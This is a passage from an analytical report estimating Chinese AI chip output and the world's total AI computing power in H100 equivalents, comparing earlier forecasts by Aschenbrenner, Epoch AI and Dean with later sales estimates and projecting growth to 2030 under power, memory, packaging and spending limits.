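The third step is the weakest because it treats everything Cambricon produced in 2024 as a Siyuan 590, though independent estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 chips support it. The final estimate hardly depends on this step, ranging from about 103,500 chips if Cambricon sold as many small chips in 2025 as in 2024 to 117,000 if it sold none. Cambricon's data-centre revenue of 6.48 billion yuan also implies a plausible price of about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) per chip, just below the reported market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan.

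The 110,000 chips provided about 29,000 H100e, at 0.26 H100e each. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei and Cambricon together supplied about 560,000 H100e in 2025, less than 6 percent of the worldwide total of more than 10 million. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong had more computing power than the two companies' combined output for the year.

Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, of which up to 300,000 would be Siyuan 590s or the newer 690s. Those 300,000 would be at most 2.7 times its 2025 sales of the 590. The full target is 4.5 times those sales, but it includes other chips. Even the smaller increase would be difficult, since Epoch AI did not expect large-scale production of the 690 until the second half of the year.

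### Chinese output in 2026

Bloomberg also reported that Huawei planned to double its 910C output in 2026. Doubling Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 gives 600,000 chips, which is fewer than SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei made in 2025. Doubling SemiAnalysis's estimate gives 1.3 million.

| Plan for 2026 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C, from Bloomberg's 2025 figure | 600,000 | 460,000 |
| Huawei 910C, from SemiAnalysis's 2025 figure | 1.3 million | 1.0 million |
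| Cambricon's flagship chips | Up to 300,000 | Up to 78,000, at the Siyuan 590's rating |

The same reported plan can therefore mean that Chinese output stagnates or roughly doubles. These are also only plans, and they leave out Huawei's other models and any extra performance from the Siyuan 690.

Many people argue that export controls speed up Chinese production by forcing companies to buy domestic chips. Cambricon's results support the demand part of this argument. One customer, probably ByteDance, provided 79 percent of its revenue in 2024. In 2025, total revenue rose more than fivefold, four new large buyers entered its top five, and its average price rose 26 percent. Epoch AI thinks the H20 restriction contributed to these changes, although the end of an early discount for ByteDance may explain some of the price increase. China's government has also contributed by urging companies to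 buy Chinese chips and keeping H200s out.

Production is harder to increase because SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Cambricon's chips, is already running at 98 percent of capacity. Buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Nvidia still had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst cited by Kok and colleagues. If Nvidia left the market, its competitors would have to multiply their sales by about 2.2 to keep the total constant.

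Huawei's other constraint is its dependence on imported memory and dies. If the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 is the number of Ascend chips that China could make without imports, and Huawei's total was about 800,000, then three quarters of its output depended on parts that the controls now target. Huawei would have to replace those parts before it could increase production. The controls also cover the equipment that Chinese factories need to expand.

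The evidence is therefore much stronger that controls increase demand for Chinese chips than that they have already increased supply. They may increase supply more over several years, as higher prices pay for new factories and developers adapt their software. 虎嗅网 reports that DeepSeek has released code for running models on Ascends and that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, designed its M4 model with Chinese chips in mind. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance also plan to move part of their Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers. While SMIC has almost no spare capacity, much of that money will probably raise prices and lengthen queues.

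## Long-range forecasts of the world's AI computing power

Huawei and Cambricon supplied less than 6 percent of the world's new AI computing power in 2025, so even a large error in estimates of their output would hardly change the global total. Forecasters want that total because it limits how large training runs can be and how many copies of a model companies can run.

Three long-range forecasts from 2024 and 2025 can now be compared with results. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast the size of the largest cluster. Epoch AI estimated how many chips a single training run could use in 2030. Romeo Dean forecast the world's total AI computing power for each year to 2027, as background to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast.

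### From 4 million to 16 million H100e

In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips had the computing power of 4 million H100s, and had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019 by that measure. In January 2026 it put the total for all major designers at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, with 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022. The two estimates cover different chips and different years, so only part of the difference between the totals is growth. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures can be added up to separate that growth from the effect of the different coverage.

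| Step | H100e (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips, February 2025 estimate | 4.0 million |
| Higher count of Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2024 | +0.7 million |
| Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips sold by the end of 2024 | +2.2 million |
| All chips sold from January to September 2025 | +9.7 million |
| All designers, September 2025 | 16.5 million |

About three quarters of the increase came from chips sold in 2025, and less than a fifth came from including other designers' chips. Unlike the later estimate, the February 2025 estimate allowed for chips going out of service, but this makes little difference. If owners had retired every chip sold in 2022 and 2023, the September 2025 total would be 1.6 million H100e lower, a drop of less than 10 percent.

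Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists sales totaling 4.5 million H100e for the last quarter of 2025. That would bring the total to 21 million at the end of the year, slightly above the 20.2 million that Epoch AI now estimates. Epoch AI's original overcount of Amazon's Trainium2 chips explains more than half the difference.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. This figure counts packages, and it matches the H100e total only because weaker chips, such as Google's older TPUs, roughly offset the stronger Blackwells.

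### Why the growth rate changed

A growth rate can be converted into a doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln (growth per year)

Computing power that grows 3.3 times a year doubles about every 7 months, while at 2.3 times a year it doubles about every 10 months. Over three years, the faster rate multiplies computing power by about 36 and the slower rate by about 12.

Epoch AI got the 3.3, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1, by fitting a trend line to the computing power sold in each quarter since 2022. Fitting the same kind of line to its published figures gives 3.4 for all designers and 2.8 for Nvidia alone. Including the other designers therefore accounts for roughly half of the rise from 2.3 to 3.3. Some of that half comes from gaps in the data, because Epoch AI's figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024 and their existing sales are counted as growth when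 they first appear.

The rest of the rise comes mainly from the choice of years. A trend that starts in 2022 gives much more weight to the 2023 surge than one that starts in 2019. The next table compares the last quarter of each year with the same quarter a year earlier.

| Last quarter of | H100e sold | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91,000 | Not available |
| 2023 | 534,000 | 5.9 times |
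| 2024 | 1.9 million | 3.6 times, or 2.9 for Nvidia and Google alone |
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 2.4 times |

Growth was therefore already slowing when Epoch AI published the figure of 3.3. In October 2026 Epoch AI revised its estimate to roughly 6 times in 2023 and about 2.5 times a year since 2024. It found some evidence of a further slowdown, but this was not statistically significant. The data did not yet include any sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so the apparent slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations.

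The 3.3 figure also describes new sales, and the total can grow at a different rate:

growth of the total = 1 + (computing power sold during the year ÷ total at the start of the year)

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added in 2025 was 2.7 times that added in 2024, while the total tripled. The total grew faster because it was still small compared with the amount added each year. If the amount added keeps growing at a steady rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate.

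### The total at the end of 2026

If quarterly sales grew at 2.5 times a year from 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, they would reach 9 million in the third quarter of 2026 and 11 million in the fourth, bringing the world total to about 42 million H100e at the end of September and 53 million at the end of December. The September total would be about 2.6 times that of a year earlier, which fits well with Li's finding that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times in a year.

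The estimates of chips sold in 2026 give a second route to the total.

| Chips sold in 2026 | Number | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 6.2 million | 2.5 | 15.5 million |
| Nvidia Rubin | 0.7 million | About 6 | 4 million |
| Google TPU | 3.1 to 3.4 million | About 2.4 | 7.5 to 8 million |
| Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Varies | Varies | Roughly 3 million |
| Total | | | About 30 million |

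Adding 30 million to the 20 million at the start of the year gives 50 million. The last row before the total is little more than a guess, because the MI455X is far more powerful than AMD's older chips and nobody has published how many AMD sold. Rubin's rating is also uncertain, since it is a projection from 2025. Neither uncertainty could change the total by more than a few million, so 50 to 53 million is a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026.

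### Aschenbrenner's clusters

Aschenbrenner published his forecast in June 2024 in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so he projected that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years. His forecast depends almost entirely on that growth rate and the cluster's starting size.

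| Around | Largest cluster | Power | Result or later projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100e | 100 megawatts | Colossus reached 100,000 in September 2024 |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | 1.1 million projected for Colossus 2 in July 2026 |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | 3.7 million projected for Hyperion at the start of 2028 |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | 25 million, if Colossus's record of March 2025 grows 2.5 times a year |

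The forecast has been accurate so far. Assuming constant growth between the table's entries for 2024 and 2026, the largest cluster in 2025 would have about 316,000 H100e. Amazon's New Carlisle site had 300,000 in June of that year. In 2026 the largest sites reached about 1 gigawatt, as he had predicted. His forecast implies growth of 3.2 times a year, almost the same as the 3.3 that Epoch AI finds for the largest single site.

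However, Aschenbrenner meant a cluster that can train one model, while Epoch AI's figures are for whole sites.

The forecast for 2028 looks less secure. If the largest cluster grew at the table's rate from 1 million H100e in mid-2026, it would have 5.6 million at the start of 2028. Hyperion would be about a third smaller than that, though a company could make up the difference by linking several sites.

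The table's power figures for later years are probably too high for the computing power listed. The table is based on 1 kilowatt per H100e in every year, but according to Epoch AI the leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. At that pace, a cluster of 10 million H100e in 2028 would need about 5 gigawatts, half of Aschenbrenner's figure.

### Epoch AI's study of 2030

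In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be in 2030 under each of four limits: electric power, chip production, training data, and the time signals take to pass through a very large system. Power was the tightest limit, allowing a run with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4.

Chip supply set a higher limit. Epoch AI estimated that one training run could use about 100 million H100e, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. This excluded chips set aside for other developers and for running models. The estimate depended most on how fast TSMC could expand its advanced packaging and how fast memory makers could expand high-bandwidth memory.

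The study was about 2030 and gave no world totals for 2025 or 2026, but its range implies growth rates that can be compared with recorded growth. If one developer can put a fifth of the world's AI computing power into a run, the world total would have to grow from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 as follows.

| Chips for one run in 2030 | World total needed | Growth per year from the end of 2025 |
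|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e | 100 million | 1.4 times |
| 100 million | 500 million | 1.9 times |
| 400 million | 2 billion | 2.5 times |

Sales growth since 2024 matches the top of the range. At the central rate of 1.9 times a year, the total would have been only 38 million H100e at the end of 2026, compared with the likely 50 to 53 million. The low end already looks too pessimistic, because the world will probably have 100 million H100e around the end of 2027. If each run used a smaller share of the world's chips, all three growth rates would be higher. At a tenth of the world's chips, the central estimate would need growth of 2.2 times a year.

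The study's power projection has also proved cautious, at least for single sites. It forecast campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and New Carlisle passed 1 gigawatt four years early.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, predicted that the world total would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He broke the growth into two parts:

growth in computing power = growth in performance per unit of chip area × growth in chip area produced

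For the first part, Dean extended Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35 times a year and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Rubin to perform six times as many 16-bit operations as an H100 on 2.4 times the silicon. That is 2.5 times as many per unit of area, which matches three years of growth at 1.35 times a year.

For the second part, he looked for the slowest step in production. Wafers were not a problem, since AI chips had used at most 3 percent of the output of TSMC's two most suitable production lines in 2023. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory were tighter. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 1.6 times a year, and SK Hynix expected demand for its memory to grow at the same rate. Dean thought both would beat those plans and double their raw capacity each year, but he divided by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make:

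2.0 ÷ 1.2 = about 1.65

1.35 × 1.65 = about 2.2 times a year

The AI 2027 scenario itself has little effect on the totals. Dean assumed that AI would help design chips in 2027, which raised that year's average performance per unit of area from 2.2 to 2.4 times an H100's. Without that assumption, the forecast for 2027 sales would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
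|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast chip area, in H100-sized chips | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Forecast performance per H100-sized area | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Forecast sales, H100e | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Estimated sales, H100e | 5.3 million | 13 to 14 million | 30 to 33 million | |
| Forecast total at year-end, H100e | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
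| Estimated total at year-end, H100e | 6.9 million | 20.2 million | 50 to 53 million | |

(The 2024 column was Dean's estimate of the recent past.)

The forecast was about 11 percent too low for the end of 2025 and will be 20 to 25 percent too low for the end of 2026. It underestimated growth by more than that, because Dean started from a higher total. He counted about 2 million H100e of chips from before 2023, while Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 and include less than 300,000 for that year. Dean expected the total to slightly more than double in 2025, but it nearly tripled in Epoch AI's data.

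Most of the 2025 error came from the number of chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia sold about 3.2 million Blackwells that year, each with two dies about as large as an H100's, plus about a million Hoppers. That makes 7.4 million H100-sized chips from Nvidia alone, more than four fifths of the 9 million Dean expected from the whole industry. His estimate of performance was better. He assumed an average of 1.22 times an H100's performance, and a Blackwell performs about 1.26 times as many operations per die as an H100.

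Dean also underestimated spending on AI data centres. He forecast $600 billion for 2026, but the four largest buyers alone plan capital expenditure of $720 to $740 billion. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI but excludes all other buyers.

Dean's forecast of how the chips would be divided was right in some cases and badly wrong in others. He expected the leading AI company to use 9 percent of the world's computing power, or about 1.6 million H100e, around the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million that December, or 8.6 percent. He predicted that China's share would stay at about 12 percent. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. But he expected xAI to grow from 200,000 H100e to 1.5 million during 2025, and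 it was using about 620,000 at the end of that year.

### Projecting from the end of 2025

Growth of 2.3 and 3.3 times a year from a total of 20 million H100e gives very different results within two years.

| End of | At 2.3 times a year | At 3.3 times a year | Dean's forecast | Estimate from sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 20 million | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 46 million | 66 million | 40 million | 50 to 53 million |
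| 2027 | 106 million | 218 million | 100 million | |

The older growth rate, 2.3, came closer for 2026, although it described only Nvidia's chips and an earlier period. It was 8 to 13 percent too low, while the newer rate, 3.3, was 25 to 32 percent too high. This was partly luck, because the older rate averaged several years of slower growth with the start of the boom, and growth after the boom's first surge happened to settle near that average. A forecast made in January 2026 with the newer rate would have been at least 13 million H100e too high by December, nearly as much as the whole industry sold in 2025.

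Dean's 100 million for the end of 2027 now looks easy to reach. Even if sales stopped growing and stayed at the pace of late 2026, roughly 10 to 11 million H100e a quarter, the total would be 90 to 98 million. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75 percent in the coming fiscal year. Epoch AI finds that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, or 1.32 times a year, so Nvidia's outlook implies growth of about 2.3 times in the computing power it sells:

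1.75 × 1.32 = 2.3

If the whole industry grew at that rate, it would sell about 70 to 76 million H100e in 2027. The world's total would pass 100 million that autumn and reach 120 to 130 million by the end of the year.

### How long growth can continue

Forecasts that extended trends have so far been more accurate than those that modelled supply limits. Dean studied packaging and memory carefully but forecast too low, while Aschenbrenner's simple extrapolation was nearly exact. One reason is that suppliers' published expansion plans reflect the orders they already have, and suppliers build more when customers offer to pay for it. KeyBanc expected the packaging capacity available to Nvidia to grow 76 percent in 2026, faster than either TSMC's earlier plan or Dean's 65 percent.

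Demand is another reason to expect more growth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens people want models to process was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. But this comparison is weak, because many of those tokens may come from small, cheap models and Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate of how fast computing power is growing.

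But trend lines become implausible over longer periods. The next table extends the growth rates to 2030 and adds a case in which the industry sells 30 million H100e in 2026 and 2.5 times as many in 2027, and annual sales then grow by a factor of only 1.7 each year.

| Growth from the end of 2025 | Total at the end of 2030, H100e | Power for data centres | Spending on chips in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
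| 2.3 times a year | 1.3 billion | 300 gigawatts | $2.7 trillion |
| 2.5 times a year | 2.0 billion | 450 gigawatts | $4.4 trillion |
| 3.3 times a year | 7.8 billion | 1,800 gigawatts | $20 trillion |
| Slowing to 1.7 times from 2028 | 0.8 billion | 200 gigawatts | $1.4 trillion |

The power column starts from about 25 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To get this number, Epoch AI's figure of 10 gigawatts for the chips sold by the previous autumn was scaled up to 20 million H100e, then doubled to cover servers, networks and cooling. The column assumes that chips keep becoming 40 percent more efficient each year. The spending column starts from Epoch AI's figure of $60 billion for the cost of chips in the last quarter of 2025, or about $13,300 per H100e. It assumes that the price halves every two and a half years.

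If computing power grew 3.3 times a year, by 2030 it would need more power than the total generating capacity of the United States, which Dean projects at 1,350 gigawatts for 2027. The other growth cases would need less, but supplying them would still be difficult. If 72 percent of the chips continued to go to the United States, growth of 2.5 times a year would take about a quarter of the country's capacity.

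Power use has already grown faster than Dean expected. He forecast 15 gigawatts for the end of 2025, while the figure above is 25. Much of the difference comes from the power allowed for equipment around the chips. Dean used 1,000 watts for an H100 and its supporting equipment, while doubling the chip's own 700 watts gives 1,400.

**Packaging and wafers.** Packaging limits the next two years, but wafers could become the tighter limit after that. Dean calculated that AI chips could use around 40 percent of TSMC's suitable capacity by 2027 if production doubled every year. Further growth would then have to come mostly from new factories, and he expected growth in chip production to fall to about 1.25 times a year. With better chips, computing power would still grow 1.7 times:

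1.25 × 1.35 = 1.7

Nomura's forecast of 29 percent more packaging output in 2028, combined with the same improvement in chips, would give almost the same figure, 1.7. The slower case in the table is based on this calculation.

**Memory.** High-bandwidth memory may have been the tightest limit in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. A Micron executive called the shortage the worst he had seen in 25 years in the industry. Newer chips make the problem worse because designers are adding memory faster than 8-bit computing power. A B200 has 192 gigabytes, or 76 per H100e. A B300 has the same 8-bit performance but about 100 gigabytes more memory, or about 115 per H100e. The same supply of memory therefore provides a third less 8-bit computing power in B300s than in B200s. Forecasts in H100e do not count the benefit of the extra memory.

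**Money.** Since computing power per dollar improves 1.32 times a year, growth of 2.5 times requires spending to grow 1.9 times:

2.5 ÷ 1.32 = 1.9

Spending by the largest buyers has grown almost this fast. Their combined capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 84 percent higher than a year earlier, which is much faster than their average growth during the boom. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, a growth rate of about 1.6 times a year.

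Forecasts for 2027 point to slower growth again. Kress told investors that analysts expected the five largest cloud companies to raise their budgets from nearly $800 billion to $1.3 trillion, an increase of about 63 percent. If computing power gets cheaper at the usual rate, that spending would make it grow just over 2.1 times. Keeping growth at 2.5 times would depend on other buyers, such as SpaceX and the AI laboratories, and most of these buyers need outside investors.

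Money will probably slow the trend before electricity does, because spending has to grow faster than power use to support the same growth in computing power. Even the slower case in the table requires $1.4 trillion for chips in 2030, excluding buildings, networks and power plants. That is more than the five largest cloud companies are expected to spend on everything in 2027. The slower case would still give the world about 800 million H100e, well above the 500 million needed for a 2030 training run of the size in Epoch AI's central estimate.
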